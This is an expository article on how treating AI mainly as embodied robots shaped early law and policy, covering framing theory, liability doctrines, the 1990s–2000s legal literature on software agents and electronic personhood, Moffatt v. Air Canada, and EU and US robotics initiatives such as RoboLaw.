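# How the robot framing shaped early AI law and policy

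## What the robot framing is, and the legal ideas it involves

The robot framing is the habit of treating artificial intelligence (AI), in law and policy, mainly as machines with bodies that act in physical space. In the 2000s and 2010s, many of the lawyers, legislators and officials who worked on AI had robots in mind, such as driverless cars, drones, surgical machines and mechanical carers for older people. The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), a resolution that called for new rules on who pays when a robot causes harm, used this framing. Proposals to give robots legal personhood and United Nations talks on autonomous weapons also used it. Later laws and policies focused on algorithms, then on AI systems and the trained models inside them.

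Two invented accidents show why the choice of example matters. In the first, a care robot in a nursing home grips a patient too hard while lifting her out of bed and breaks her arm. In the second, a man lets a computer program with no body pay his bills, and it transfers all the money in his bank account to a stranger's. The patient has a physical injury, and an inspector can take apart the robot, which has its manufacturer's name on the casing. The account holder has no physical injury, no machine to inspect and no obvious manufacturer to identify. One company may have trained the model behind the program, another may have built it into an app, and copies may be making the same mistake in thousands of other accounts.

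A legislator who pictures a robot in a nursing home will probably think of safety tests, registration and compulsory insurance. If the example is instead a program that makes payments from a customer's bank account, the legislator will want to know what the program had permission to do, whether its payments bind the customer, and whether the problem lies in the model, because other products that use the model would then share it.

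### Framing and limited attention

The idea of framing came to policy studies largely from research on communication. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, defined it as selecting some aspects of a perceived reality and making them more salient, meaning easier to notice, understand or remember. People can use a frame to define a problem, identify its cause, make a moral judgment and recommend a remedy, and many frames combine several of these. In Entman's example, journalists who used the cold war frame in American news presented civil wars abroad as a problem, communist rebels as the cause, and American support for the other side as the remedy.

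The best-known evidence Entman cites is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When they described the programmes by the number of lives saved, 72 percent chose the one that would save 200 people for certain. When they described them by the number of deaths, only 22 percent chose that same programme, under which 400 people would die.

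In law and policy, a typical case can have the same effect as the wording did there. The Bolkestein Directive was a proposal to complete the EU's internal market in services, with many different consequences. *The Two Faces of Framing* (Baumgartner and Mahoney, 2007) recounts how critics focused on the "Polish plumber", a low-wage worker who would arrive from the east, until the debate came to be about him. Such an outcome can arise without anyone planning it in full. Of 82 EU lobbyists whom Mahoney interviewed, only 28 changed their arguments to suit the person they were talking to, and no single lobbyist controls what everyone else finds important. The robot framing could likewise have developed without anyone designing it.

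Entman argued that what a frame leaves out matters, because people respond differently when they know one interpretation of a problem and little about the alternatives. A widely accepted term can convey a frame by itself, so that anyone who uses another word risks sounding unreliable or going unheard. "Robot" may have been such a term. But Entman also warned that finding a frame in a text does not show that it influenced readers, and this warning applies to any argument based on how often policy documents mention robots.

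Limited attention is a separate idea. In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (first published in 1993), Jones and Baumgartner followed several American policies, including nuclear energy and smoking, over long periods and found long stretches of stability separated by short bursts of change. During the stable stretches, a small group of specialists often runs a policy area, and a powerful supporting idea keeps outsiders from interfering. Civilian nuclear power is the standard example. While people associated it with economic progress and technical expertise, its specialists largely controlled the policy. The specialists' control began to collapse once opponents raised images of danger and environmental damage, as Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006) describe in *Essays on Policy Dynamics*.

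Baumgartner and colleagues explain that communities of specialists can work on thousands of issues at once, but the institutions at the top, in their case Congress and the presidency, take up high-profile issues only one or a few at a time. Large changes tend to happen at the top. Policy on an issue that never gets there can still change, but usually in small steps.

### Robots, software agents, systems and models

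There is no fully agreed definition of "robot". Under a common three-part test, a robot senses its surroundings, processes what it senses, and acts on the world. *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw* (Calo, 2015) brought this test into legal argument and gave two examples that fail it. A laptop with a camera does not act on the world, and a remote-control car leaves the processing to its driver. The care robot meets all three conditions. Embodiment means having a physical body through which a system senses and acts, and the Parliament's 2017 description of a "smart robot" included at least a minor physical body.

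A software agent is a program without a body that acts for a user. An early, simple example is the bidding program on an auction site, which raises a buyer's offer step by step up to a limit the buyer sets. "AI agent" is the current name for a software agent built on an AI model, such as a coding assistant that runs commands on a computer. The term has no legal definition in the EU. In its answers to questions about the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, the European Commission describes an AI agent as something that receives and processes input from its environment, then takes actions that may affect that environment. This is close to sensing, thinking and acting, but without a body. The Commission sees no need for a separate legal category, because the Act's rules on AI systems and general-purpose AI models already cover agents.

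The Act defines an AI system, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy. It infers from its input how to produce outputs, such as predictions or decisions, "that can influence physical or virtual environments". Because the definition includes virtual environments, an AI system doesn't need a body, and both ChatGPT and a program that ranks job applications qualify.

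Some definitions of AI still resemble the robot test. In 2018 an expert group at the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy market economies, described an AI system as having sensors, operational logic and actuators, the parts that change the environment. The description appears in the OECD's *How artificial intelligence works*. The resemblance probably comes from a textbook account of agents rather than from ideas about robots carried over into AI law. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents along with the academic literature. They traced most official definitions to the OECD's work and, behind it, to Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook, which describes agents as things that perceive and act, including programs.

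A general-purpose AI model can do many tasks, and companies can build it into many products. GPT-3.5, which powered ChatGPT in early 2023, is an example. A model becomes a system only when someone adds other parts, such as a user interface. This difference can determine what a regulator's order achieves. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the way its developer, OpenAI, had collected and processed personal data to train GPT-3.5. The service returned after OpenAI added disclosures. Sun and colleagues point out that the restriction applied to the service and not to the model, where the data may already have been embedded.

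Model-level risk comes from what a trained model can do or tends to do, whatever product contains it. Suppose a model can find and exploit security holes in software. It can do so whether a company sells it as a coding tool or uses it to answer a shop's customers, unless someone removes or blocks the ability. The AI Act has a narrower legal term, "systemic risk", for large-scale risks specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models.

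These terms overlap. A care robot that runs on a general-purpose model is both a robot and an AI system, and its model can pose the same model-level risk as the bill-paying program.

### Legal persons and kinds of liability

Legal personality is the capacity to hold rights and duties in law. Human beings have it, and so do companies. For example, a bakery that trades as a limited company can own its ovens, sign a lease, sue a supplier and owe money to a bank in its own name. If it fails, the shareholders normally lose only what they put in. Legislatures gave companies this status because it is useful, not because anyone thinks companies have minds. People still have to act on a company's behalf.

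Robots and programs have no legal personality. The European Parliament noted in 2017 that a robot could not itself be liable for damage to others, and the AI Act likewise places its duties on people, companies and public bodies. Electronic personhood is the proposal to give some robots or AI systems legal personality. Attribution leaves the machine without any legal status and treats what it does as the act of the person or company that uses it.

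When a machine causes harm, the victim bears the loss unless some person or company has to pay for it. Much of the robot debate was about which of a few established grounds to use for making someone pay.

- **Fault liability** makes people pay for harm that they caused by failing to take reasonable care. The patient with the broken arm would have to show, for example, that the nursing home had skipped the robot's maintenance.
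- **Strict liability** is a duty to pay for harm without proof of fault. The patient would need to prove only her injury and the causal link between it and the robot's harmful functioning.
- **Product liability** makes a producer pay for harm that a defective product causes. Under the EU directive of 1985, which governed such claims during the robot debate, the patient had to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them, but not that the manufacturer had been careless.

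The Parliament doubted that these rules would be enough for robots that learn from their own experience and so behave in ways their makers cannot foresee. A victim might then find neither a careless person nor a defect. Still, the broken arm is the kind of harm most familiar in liability law. The empty bank account is a harder case, because in the United States and other common-law countries the economic loss rule bars many negligence claims for purely financial loss, and lawyers disagreed for decades about whether a program was a "product".

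### What a resolution of the European Parliament can do

A vote of the European Parliament alone does not make a law, though readers can easily mistake it for one. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws. The Parliament, elected by voters, and the Council, made up of national ministers, then amend and adopt them. With few exceptions, the Parliament cannot introduce a bill itself. Under Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a majority of its members can ask the Commission to make a proposal. The Commission may decline, but must give its reasons.

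On 16 February 2017 the Parliament used this power to ask the Commission to propose a directive on civil law rules on robotics. A directive sets a result that each member state must achieve through its own national law. The Parliament wanted the legislation to cover legal questions foreseeable over the next 10 to 15 years, and it attached recommendations on what the proposal should contain.

The European Parliament's 2017 resolution created no rights or duties for robot makers, owners or victims. It listed electronic personhood as one of several options for the Commission to study. By contrast, the AI Act is a regulation that applies directly across the EU, and the Parliament and the Council adopted it together on a proposal from the Commission. The resolution is better evidence of what members of the Parliament had noticed by 2017, and what they wanted the Commission to work on, than of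 what the law was.

### The question of delay

The robot framing may have delayed lawmakers' attention to software agents and model-level risk, either through the framing itself or through limited attention. Lawmakers who pictured a machine with arms may not have thought of a software agent with access to a bank account, or they may have thought of it but had no room for it on a crowded agenda.

The existence of many documents about robots cannot settle whether lawmakers neglected software. Baumgartner and colleagues describe a bottleneck at the top of government, and specialists in data protection or financial regulation could still have been working on software. The Parliament did not overlook software entirely in 2017, since its resolution mentions algorithmic decision-making and machines that negotiate and conclude contracts. Sun and colleagues date the concept of a foundation model,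 the forerunner of the legal term "general-purpose AI model", to 2021, so lawmakers can hardly have neglected such models in 2012. Software agents are much older, so the answer may be different for them.

Sun and colleagues found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms, but only 43 of "AI model" and related terms. They connect the gap to a governance debate that had concentrated on systems. The count is evidence that models came late to the debate, but only weak evidence that robots were the reason, because an AI system need not have a body.

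## How the law dealt with software agents before robots, 1992 to 2011

Lawyers were writing about software agents 25 years before the European Parliament voted on its robotics resolution. They asked whether a program could manage a trust, whether a contract was valid if no human had read it, and who should pay when programs did unforeseen damage. The programs they knew were simple. *Spirits in a Material World* (Kerr, 1999) describes an early one, Maxim, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which tracked how its user dealt with email and offered suggestions once it could predict the user's choices well enough. But lawyers were already thinking about programs that would negotiate, buy and invest without supervision. *Bridging the Accountability Gap* (Koops, Hildebrandt and Jaquet-Chiffelle, 2010) surveyed nearly two decades of this work.

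### A program as trustee

The usual starting point is Lawrence Solum's *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (1992). Solum asked whether an AI could serve as a trustee, managing property for someone else's benefit, because he wanted to avoid arguing about whether a machine can think.

As Koops and colleagues recount, Solum imagined a program that takes over a trustee's work in steps. At first it advises a human trustee on investments, and the trustee makes all the final decisions. Once the program invests better than the trustee, the person who sets up the trust requires the trustee to follow its advice. The trustee then does little except sign letters the program has written. Finally, the person setting up the trust leaves out the human trustee, to save money or for fear that a human might embezzle.

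Solum considered the objections that a program has no money to compensate the trust if it invests carelessly, and that a court cannot usefully punish it if it steals. He replied that insurance could cover carelessness and that a program incapable of stealing needs no deterrent, though he found it hard to imagine a program being criminally guilty. He gave more weight to the objection that a program only follows rules, so it would not know what to do if circumstances changed unexpectedly or if fairness required departing from the trust's literal terms. His answer was a limited legal personality, under which the program would run simple trusts and a human would take over whenever something unexpected came up. Most decisions in such a trust are routine, and Solum thought the human might seldom have to make one, which is a reason not to call the human the real trustee.

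Solum's AI trustee needed no body, because it only bought shares, made payments and wrote letters. Solum then asked whether an AI could ever claim constitutional rights, and he made the answer depend largely on evidence about consciousness, intentions and feelings, not on whether the AI was biological.

### Karnow's register

Curtis Karnow's *Liability for Distributed Artificial Intelligences* (1996) dealt with damage caused by many programs working together across a network. Karnow expected some of their decisions to be "pathological", meaning harmful in ways that neither designers nor users could foresee. He thought better programming would not prevent this, because a program that always behaved predictably would be useless for the job.

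Anyone who sues over such decisions must normally show that the defendant's conduct was the proximate cause of the harm, which roughly means that the harm was a reasonably foreseeable result. Even strict liability requires proof of causation. If several programs on different machines contributed to a loss, and some of them changed their own code, a court may be unable to identify one whose owner should pay.

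Karnow therefore proposed a "Turing Registry". Developers would submit software agents for certification, and the registry would rate each agent's risk and charge a premium that rose with the agent's intelligence. If a certified agent was involved in damage, insurance would compensate the victim without proof of proximate cause. Karnow hoped the scheme would largely police itself, because developers would have to register if websites rejected uncertified agents.

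Koops and colleagues doubted that a registry could identify an agent that keeps changing and has no clear boundaries on the network. Kerr objected to the cost and asked who would govern a registry for cross-border transactions. He thought a few changes to statutes would achieve the same result for contracts more cheaply. He conceded that Karnow was mainly worried about negligence claims and might one day be right about those, but wrote in 1999 that "that day has not yet arrived". His reasons for waiting did not involve robots. In 2017 the European Parliament proposed a register for robots.

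### Contracts that no human has read

Contract law traditionally requires an agreement between two legal persons who are capable of making a contract. A vending machine causes no difficulty, because its owner has fixed the product and the price in advance. Kerr expected later programs to work out the terms themselves. If a stationer's program agrees a price for paper with a supplier's program overnight, and neither business knows about the deal, it is hard to say who agreed to it.

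Koops and colleagues set out four solutions that Tom Allen and Robin Widdison had considered in *Can Computers Make Contracts?* (1996):

- Courts could relax the requirement of intention and accept the user's general willingness to make contracts through the program.
- They could treat the program as a tool of communication, like a telephone.
- They could refuse to enforce such contracts, though this would discourage trade, because a business often cannot tell how autonomous the program at the other end is.
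- The law could make the program a legal person.

Courts reached different answers. Balke and Eymann (2008), in *The Conclusion of Contracts by Software Agents*, compare two cases about automated ordering, neither involving sophisticated agents. In 1989 a US federal court held that a drug company's telephone ordering computer had not accepted a customer's order by issuing a tracking number. A German court held a seller to the automatic replies of its online shop, even though the system had offered the goods for less than the seller intended.

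Legislators mostly treated the program as a tool. In 1996 the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) published a model law, a template for national legislatures, that attributed automatically generated messages to the person on whose behalf the computer had sent them. The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a template for the US states, dealt with automated contracts more directly. Under its section 14, which the West Virginia Legislature's *Automated transaction* reproduces, two programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions or the resulting terms. A program and a person can also form one, for example when a shopper clicks a button that she knows will complete a purchase. Section 14 leaves the contract's terms to other law, which the version enacted by the Maine Legislature describes as "the substantive law applicable"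 to the contract.

Section 9 attributes a record produced by a person's electronic agent to that person. Balke and Eymann quote the drafters' explanation that the actions of machines "will bind the user of the machine". The Act defines an electronic agent as a computer program or other automated means that starts an action or responds to one without human review. This definition covers a simple bidding program and seems to cover a current AI agent. The drafters foresaw programs that learn from experience and rewrite their own instructions, and they expected courts to interpret the definition accordingly.

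Every state except New York has adopted the Act, as has the District of Columbia, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Section 14 still appeared in the Massachusetts General Court's *Automated transactions; contracts* in March 2026. The European Union's 2000 directive on electronic commerce is more general and requires member states to allow contracts by electronic means. Balke and Eymann found that the directive's explanatory notes mention intelligent electronic agents but its articles do not.

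Specialists in commercial law did most of this work, which probably needed little attention from the top of government. It dealt with the validity of contracts and left the damage that worried Karnow to the ordinary law of liability.

Kerr saw a good reason for attribution. A person who signs a contract without reading it is normally bound by it, because other people rely on the signature. Someone who lets a program trade creates similar reliance and is also in the best position to control the risk. But Kerr disliked the lack of a limit. Section 10 of the Act lets an individual escape the effect of a mistake made while dealing with a program, but has no equivalent for a business whose own program malfunctions. A companion proposal for contracts about computer information made an exception for an "electronic mistake" but did not define the term.

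Kerr wanted to borrow the limit from the law of agency, the rules for people who act on behalf of others. His precedent was the Roman slave, who was not a legal person but could make contracts for a master. The master owed nothing under such a contract unless he had authorized it. Kerr noticed that this rule could also be unfair, since a cunning master might send out a slave without clear authority and keep only the good bargains. Modern agency law has ways of preventing that, but it applies only to legal persons, so a legislature would have to extend it to programs.

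### Proposals for electronic persons

In 2003 and 2004, Steffen Wettig and Eberhard Zehendner tried to fit software agents into German law. According to Koops and colleagues, they considered three categories and rejected each of them. A software agent could not be a representative, because a representative has to be a legal person and a program that acted without authority could not pay the other side. It was not a messenger, because it influences the terms instead of only delivering someone else's decision. It also differed from a child with limited capacity, because it makes contracts for its user rather than for itself.

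Wettig and Zehendner therefore proposed an "e-Person". A company could enter its software agent in a public register, which would state what the agent was competent to do and the limit of its liability. They called a registered agent a "Ltd. Agent". The company would know its maximum loss, and a trading partner could check the agent's ability to pay without tracing its owner. Companies could still use unregistered agents but would remain responsible for everything those agents did.

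Gunther Teubner (2006) argued on more sociological grounds that an entity does not need a mind or a soul to become a legal person. In his view, people already treat some unpredictable non-humans as partners in communication, and the law can stabilize this by giving them a status. His candidates were adaptable software agents and animals, or combinations of these with humans, and he allowed for different degrees of legal personality.

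Andreas Matthias (2007) started from accidents, describing an "accountability gap" that arises when nobody has enough control over a learning machine to fairly take responsibility for it. His examples included drones and digital pets as well as software. Matthias argued that some future machines could carry legal responsibility themselves, because they could learn from a court's decisions, earn money and buy insurance. He even thought punishing a machine could serve as retribution if it satisfied the victim. Koops and colleagues found the case for contracts and compensation stronger than the case for punishment.

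Samir Chopra and Laurence White came to support legal personhood for artificial agents more gradually. In their 2004 conference paper, *Artificial Agents*, they concluded that contracts alone did not justify it, because simpler solutions would do. By 2011 they were arguing for it in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents*, according to the publisher's description of the book.

Koops and colleagues thought that existing law worked well enough for the agents of 2010. They suggested limited legal personality with strict liability as a possible later step, and full personality only if machines became self-conscious. They thought conscious self-reflection, if it ever emerged, might well come from a network of programs rather than a humanlike robot. Their survey also covered pseudonyms, game avatars and robots, but they considered software agents the likeliest candidates for legal personality.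 Legal scholars were still writing about software in 2010, although their articles are weak evidence of what legislators were thinking about.

### An order for 1,000 units instead of 10

An invented example shows the practical difference between attribution, agency law and personhood. A garden centre uses a program to reorder stock. Because of a fault, the program orders 1,000 pumps at $50 each instead of 10, and the bill is $50,000 instead of $500. No employee sees the order. The supplier's program accepts it and the pumps arrive a week later.

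Under attribution, the garden centre has probably bought 1,000 pumps. Section 14 lets the two programs form the contract, and section 9 treats the order as the garden centre's own. Section 10 doesn't help the garden centre, because no human made the slip. The result could be different if an employee had typed two extra zeros on the supplier's website and the site gave no chance to correct the order. The employee could then undo the order by reporting the slip promptly and returning the pumps unused.

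The garden centre might still rely on the ordinary law of mistake. Balke and Eymann report that in Britain and the United States, a seller cannot hold a buyer to an offer that the seller knows, or has reason to know, is an accident. A supplier that had never sold the garden centre more than a dozen pumps might therefore have trouble enforcing the order. Kerr was less hopeful, arguing that if the law treats the program's order as the garden centre's own act, the garden centre has not made a mistake. Its remaining option would be to claim against the program's developer, whose contract may exclude such claims.

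Under agency law, the result depends on the program's authority. Suppose the garden centre had authorized orders of up to 20 pumps. It would still have to pay for 1,000 if it had led the supplier to believe the program could place orders of that size, for example by paying for similar orders before. Lawyers call this apparent authority. Without it, the garden centre can refuse the pumps, and the supplier bears its own losses. The supplier cannot sue the program, which is not a person, though Chopra and White suggest that it might have a product liability claim against the designer. If the price of pumps has gone up, the garden centre may prefer to keep the pumps and approve the order afterwards. Kerr points out that it can do so only if the supplier knew the program was acting for someone else, which gives businesses a reason to disclose that they use such programs.

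If the program were a legal person, the garden centre would again owe nothing for an unauthorized order, but the supplier could sue the program for exceeding its authority. How much the supplier recovered would depend on the program's money or insurance. If a register that followed Wettig and Zehendner's model limited the program's liability to $10,000 and the supplier lost $15,000, the supplier would bear the other $5,000.

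Chopra and White also saw a way to limit attribution without agency law or personhood. US contract law usually holds a party to what a reasonable person on the other side would think it had agreed to, not to what it privately intended. Kerr thought this principle would fail once a program made offers that its user did not know about or predict. Chopra and White replied that a program, like a good employee, can be predictable without supervision. On their view, an unsupervised order for 10 pumps would bind the garden centre, but an order for 1,000 would not if the supplier had no good reason to think the garden centre would agree to it.

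They left open who should bear the risk, which they considered a difficult economic question. But they expected attribution to last for some time because it was convenient and just.

### Attribution since 2024

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a passenger had asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. According to the chatbot, passengers could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. Air Canada's actual policy did not allow applications after travel, and the airline refused to pay. As the small-claims tribunal in British Columbia understood its defence, the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument and awarded C$650.88 in damages, holding Air Canada responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from an ordinary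 page or a chatbot.

The legal ground was negligent misrepresentation, one of the exceptions under which common-law courts award damages for purely financial loss. The tribunal therefore applied attribution to bad advice as well as to contracts, although its decisions do not bind other courts.

UNCITRAL returned to the subject with its Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024). Unless the parties have agreed on another procedure, the model law attributes the action of an automated system to the person who uses the system for that purpose, even if the result was unexpected. But the other party cannot rely on an action that the user could not reasonably have expected if that party knew or should have known that the user did not expect it. A supplier that knew the garden centre's usual orders would probably lose. Kerr had found such a limit missing from most of the statutes of the 1990s. Like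 the 1996 text, the model law has no force until a legislature adopts it.

The use of "agent" for AI systems is still disputed. *McCullagh on Silicon Agents* (2026), a Legal Theory Blog post, carries the abstract of an article in which Adrian McCullagh of the University of Queensland argues that "AI agent" is a technological label and not an accurate legal description. He argues that AI systems cannot give legal assent, hold property or act as trustees because they have no legal personality. Solum, who runs the blog, had proposed in 1992 that AI systems be given a limited legal personality so that they could act as trustees.

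Some scholars still propose personhood for AI. Jason Allen and Florian Gamper of Singapore Management University reject both that idea and the view of AI systems as "mere tools", according to Legal Theory Blog's *Allen & Gamper on Artificial Intelligence, Liability and Agency* (2026). They would keep liability with people and companies, but its form would depend on how transparent, predictable and closely supervised a system is. The options range from ordinary fault liability to strict liability and outright prohibition.

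McCullagh also considers what happens when a hacker takes control of an AI system and causes a loss. The developer or the business using the system is ordinarily liable only if its own conduct, such as poor security, contributed to the risk, so some victims may be able to claim only against the hacker. He thinks legislators should consider strict liability or compulsory insurance, which would be close to what Karnow proposed in 1996.

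## How governments and research funders took up robots

While lawyers debated who should pay when a program makes a bad bargain, industry ministries and research funders were planning for robots, which they saw as a new industry. Andrea Bertolini and Erica Palmerini, two legal scholars in Pisa, set out the case for this view in a study for the European Parliament, published in *Upcoming Issues of EU Law* (Heusel, Ballesteros and colleagues, 2014). They cited a McKinsey forecast that advanced robotics could have an economic impact of $1.7 trillion to $4.5 trillion a year by 2025, roughly half of it from improving and extending people's lives. They also warned that robots would reach Europe's streets and homes whatever its legislators did, and that if Europe acted late, those robots would follow the standards of countries such as China or South Korea.

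Ageing was another reason. European governments expected more old people and fewer carers, and robots that could fetch pills or help someone bathe looked like a way to ease a shortage they already had to plan for. Driverless cars and drones got officials' attention more directly, because they were about to enter roads and airspace that governments already controlled, and officials had to decide whether to allow them.

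Under the EU's research programme for 2014 to 2020, the European Commission and the robotics industry formed a partnership called SPARC, with about €700 million in public funding. euRobotics, which was itself the private partner, calls SPARC the largest civilian robotics research programme in the world at the time in *A Unified Vision for European Robotics* (2024). *Make Way for the Robots!* (Rommetveit, van Dijk and Gunnarsdóttir, 2019) describes a network of people in industry, science, policy and law who worked to legitimize this agenda and used "roadmaps" to keep one another in line with it. On this account, lawyers helped build the robotics programme as well as commenting on it.

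### Early declarations and principles

In February 2004, participants in an international robot fair in Fukuoka, Japan, issued a World Robot Declaration. They expected the next generation of robots to live alongside people as partners, help them physically and psychologically, and contribute to a safe and peaceful society. The declaration also called for standards, for special test zones, and for public bodies to start using robots. It had no legal force and was at least as much a plan for a market as a statement of ethics.

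In 2007 the South Korean government announced an ethics charter for robots that would cover both people who abuse robots and robots that harm people. The next year the country enacted a law to promote the development and distribution of "intelligent robots". Its stated purpose, which Bertolini and Palmerini quote, was to improve citizens' quality of life and the national economy by developing the robot industry. The law defined an intelligent robot as a mechanical device that perceives its environment, judges the situation and moves by itself. A share-trading program can do the first two but doesn't move, so it fell outside the definition.

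In Britain the initiative came from research funders. In September 2010 the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and the Arts and Humanities Research Council brought together experts from technology, industry, law, the arts and the social sciences, who wrote five principles for people who design, build and use robots:

- Nobody should design a robot solely or mainly to kill or harm people, except in the interests of national security.
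- Humans, not robots, are the responsible agents, and they should design and operate robots to comply with existing law, including privacy law.
- Robots are products, and their makers should ensure that they are safe and secure.
- Designers should not deceive vulnerable users, for example by giving a robot the appearance of feelings in order to exploit them.
- It should be possible to find out who is legally responsible for any robot.

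The group suggested a register like the one for cars to carry out the last principle. It would identify a responsible person, whereas Karnow had proposed a register to insure victims against damage that nobody could trace. The British principles were not law either. Although the group wrote them for robots, most would suit a software agent just as well, since a program that pays bills should also be secure and have someone responsible for it.

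### Driverless cars and drones in the United States

Nevada passed the first law on driverless cars in 2011 after lobbying by Google, which probably wanted to be sure its cars were legal. *The Case for a Federal Robotics Commission* (2014), Calo's paper for the Brookings Institution, recounts how the legislature got the definition wrong. The law counted a vehicle as autonomous if artificial intelligence replaced a human operator in any way. Critics pointed out that ordinary cars already did this, for example when a crash-avoidance system braked for an obstacle. Many cars on sale would have faced heavy obligations meant for driverless ones, and Nevada had to repeal the definition and write another.

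Drone laws tended to be too narrow. Congress told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in 2012 to plan for drones in the national airspace by 2015, and some states passed their own laws on drone use. These laws nearly always borrowed the FAA's definition of an unmanned aircraft. A police force could therefore avoid them by using a robot that climbs buildings, or one that an officer throws over a wall, even though the pictures might be just as intrusive.

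Calo predicted in 2010 that drones would start a national debate about privacy, because people can easily picture a metal object overhead that they associate with war. Data collection over the internet is harder to picture. By 2014 legislators and the public had reacted strongly to drones. Calo's explanation of how embodiment attracts political attention is plausible and fits Entman's idea of salience, but it rests on one technology, and Calo did not measure the effect.

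### The proposal for a federal robotics commission

Calo began his case for a new agency with complaints from Toyota drivers that their cars accelerated unexpectedly. Congress told the Department of Transportation to look for electronic causes. The department's road safety agency lacked the expertise to separate software faults from mechanical ones, so it turned to NASA, whose engineers cleared the software in February 2011. Calo thought the government could not keep relying on NASA to examine cars.

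Calo proposed a small body of engineers and experts in law and policy. It would fund basic research, advise other agencies and legislators, bring companies and researchers together, and file briefs in court cases that depended on complicated software and hardware. It would not make rules, at least at first, because he thought general enforcement would do harm while the technology was so new. One of his precedents was the Federal Radio Commission, which Congress created in the 1920s to deal with broadcasting and later replaced with the Federal Communications Commission.

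Calo conceded that existing bodies, such as the government's standards institute and the White House science office, could do some of the work. But he expected that spreading expertise among them would become awkward as robots grew more important, and he thought bodies with narrow jobs would make poor general advisers. He feared that without a new body, each agency would keep learning about its own machines and not share what it learned. The people working on driverless cars, for instance, rarely discussed drones, which raised similar safety and privacy problems.

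Despite its name, the commission would have dealt with software too. Calo wanted it to advise the Securities and Exchange Commission on high-speed trading, which had come under scrutiny since the "flash crash" of 2010, when share prices fell sharply within minutes. He also asked whether the creator of a program that bought random items on Amazon could be prosecuted if it bought something illegal where the creator lived. Calo believed that embodiment raised distinctive legal problems, but he still discussed these programs under the heading of robotics, where a legislator interested only in software might not look.

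Congress did not create the commission Calo proposed. More than a decade later, according to the trade publication The Robot Report, three members of the House of Representatives introduced a National Commission on Robotics Act. Their commission would assess American competitiveness in robotics and recommend policies. Calo had also worried that other countries would overtake the United States, but he wrote more about the mistakes of agencies and courts.

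### RoboLaw's budget and method

The EU's main legal project on robots was RoboLaw. *Regulatory challenges of robotics* (Leenes, Palmerini and colleagues, 2017) describes it as the first project devoted entirely to law and robotics to receive money from the Commission's research programmes. It cost €1,908,342, of which the EU paid €1,497,966, according to *ROBOLAW*, a copy of the EU's project record. Palmerini coordinated the project from the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna in Pisa, which received €659,366 of the EU's money. Tilburg University received €454,600, and the University of Reading and universities in Munich and Berlin shared the remaining €384,000. The project began in March 2012. LMU Munich's *Project Description* gives a planned length of 24 months, but the project ran until the end of May 2014.

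Its original subject was closer to medicine than to cars. CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, lists an objective of studying bionics, neural interfaces and nanotechnologies, "with a special focus on human enhancement". The researchers were to find out how these technologies affected the law and then write guidelines for the Commission.

The RoboLaw project began by mapping existing law in a 259-page inventory, *Robolaw D3.1* (Leenes, Olislaegers and colleagues, 2012). For this purpose, the project defined robots broadly. Its *Final Report Summary* lists industrial robots, care robots, autonomous vehicles, people with robotic body parts and "softbots (autonomous software agents)", which would have included a program that bought paper for a stationer.

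The inventory covered five legal subjects: safety and consumer rules, liability, intellectual property, data protection, and the capacity to carry out legal transactions. Software agents came mainly under the last. The researchers found that no country they studied gave robots legal personality, so all of them relied on attribution. They noted that software agents were taking over more human tasks, and that care robots might one day need to buy food, medicine or bus tickets for the people they looked after. Such purchases would raise the same question as earlier automated contracts.

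The researchers knew the earlier literature. One of them, Bert-Jaap Koops, had co-written the 2010 survey that identified software agents as the most likely candidates for legal personality. But RoboLaw's final report dismisses many of the studies since the 1980s, many of them on software agents, as "sketchy in nature" and lacking concrete rules for actual legal systems. This criticism was too harsh, since most US states had already enacted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, and Wettig and Zehendner had tested software agents against German law one category at a time.

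After the inventory, the team classified robots by type and use, wrote ethical analyses and consulted people with an interest in the subject. It held three meetings, in Reading, Munich and Pisa, between June 2013 and January 2014. Its list of groups to consult included robot producers, factory owners, insurers, trade unions, surgeons who used robots, disabled people, carers and "cyborgs". The list had no category for software companies or businesses that traded through programs, though people from those businesses may have come under another heading.

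### The guidelines and their four case studies

RoboLaw released its *Guidelines on Regulating Robotics* on 22 September 2014, as Siegel (2014), in *Robot jurisprudence*, reports. The researchers had decided against a single code for all robots. They thought a robot's ability to act alone or to learn was not in itself a reason for new rules. A robot vacuum cleaner and a driverless car both work unattended, but only one of them can kill a pedestrian. They therefore examined one kind of machine at a time and asked what effect the existing law would have on it. RoboLaw's report describes four case studies:

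- **Automated cars.** The Tilburg team found that product liability might discourage manufacturers from selling them. It suggested that insurance could reduce this effect while still giving manufacturers a reason to build safe cars, and recommended serious consideration of Sweden's system, in which an injured person claims from the insurer of the vehicle they were in.
- **Surgical robots.** EU rules on medical devices controlled the safety of the machine but ignored the skill of the surgeon. The researchers proposed special training, a final exam and a European certificate.
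- **Prostheses.** These were robotic replacements for missing limbs. The researchers feared that product liability gave poor incentives to their makers and users, and argued for other ways to ensure safety and compensate victims.
- **Care robots.** The researchers looked at safety, liability and whether people would accept the machines. They were also concerned that a robot might isolate an old person or make her dependent on it.

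In all four case studies, software mattered only as part of a machine that could injure somebody, such as a driverless car. The guidelines had no case study of a program that trades shares, concludes contracts or decides who gets a loan.

Bertolini explained the selection in *RoboLaw* (2014), an article for the robotics news site Robohub. The team considered how new and relevant each technology was and how much it might affect society. It also had to choose from technologies its own engineers understood. Bertolini named drones and military robots as important omissions. He mentioned softbots among the many things people call robots, but not among the omissions.

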